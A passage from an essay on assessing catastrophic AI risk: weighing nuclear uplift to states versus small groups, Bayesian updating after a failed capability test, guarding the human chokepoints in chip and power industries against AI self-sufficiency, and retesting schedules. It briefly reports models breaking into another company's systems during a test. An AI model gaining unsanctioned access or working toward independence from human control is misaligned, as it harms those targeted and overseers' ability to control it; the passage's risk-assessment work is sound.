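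The last two rows show why the assessor has to say which harm they are counting. If the state would almost never use its weapon and the groups often would, a hundred groups add more than twice as much to the chance of a nuclear attack as the state does. The groups are not necessarily the greater risk, though, because the table leaves out that a state could build a whole arsenal and that its neighbours might arm themselves in response. The starting chance for small groups is also the most uncertain number. If it were one in ten million instead of one in a million, the hundred groups would add only 45 to the chance of use, well below the state's 200.

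A finding that a model working alone can't design an enrichment plant changes very little in this table. The small groups would have to steal or buy their material anyway, and the state has engineers who can correct the model's mistakes. The state's gain depends on how much the model helps those engineers, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

### Using a negative result

A good negative result should still change an assessor's mind to some extent. Suppose that before the test she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model can design a chip plant. She also thinks that a capable model would fail the test 30 per cent of the time, because of a poor set-up or bad luck, and that an incapable one would always fail. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable is:

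(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.07

Her estimate falls from 20 per cent to 7. She can also cut her estimate for any route to disaster that needs this ability to about a third of what it was, but she has no reason to cut the others. If she had given the routes that need it a 1 per cent chance over the next two years and all other routes 3 per cent, her total would fall from 4 per cent to about 3.35. A much better test could bring the total close to 3 per cent but not below it.

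The result also helps her decide what to protect. If a model can't replace a chip industry or supply fissile material, the people, machines and materials it can't replace are worth guarding. For nuclear weapons, this means securing existing stocks of uranium and plutonium and watching for the equipment and large facilities that production needs. For AI independence, it means knowing which jobs in the chip and power industries still depend on people, and deciding deliberately which of them should continue to. Lee would keep AI out of control of weapons and key infrastructure. One of his readers objected that this would give up a great deal of productivity, and suggested making AI systems want what people want instead. Lee's approach would reduce productivity, but the two can be combined, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems will want what people want.

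Some of these barriers could fall without any improvement in the model. Thieves might steal fissile material, or a chipmaker might automate its maintenance to save money. Cotra therefore wants somebody to map everything that goes into making and running AI, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting that work. A rise in that number should prompt a new assessment even if no new model has come out.

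After a negative result, the assessor should set a date for retesting, because newer models may succeed. If Cotra is right that companies would put a new ability to use within a couple of years, yearly tests would give at least about a year's warning before AI became self-sufficient. If Lee is right, the warning would be much longer. Misuse may follow without such a delay, because an engineer can use a new model on the day it comes out.

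Models' inability to design such plants doesn't justify a lower risk estimate for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker on a computer network gets feedback from the target within seconds and needs no factory, and models have already broken into another company's systems during a test. In biology, models have raised novices' odds of writing a feasible protocol and outperformed experts on some troubleshooting tasks. The reason for a failure at plant design matters a little. A model that failed because it lost track of its own decisions after a few weeks might also struggle with a long hacking campaign. But if it failed because it had never seen a fab's records, the failure isn't evidence of how well it can attack a network or advise someone in a biology laboratory.
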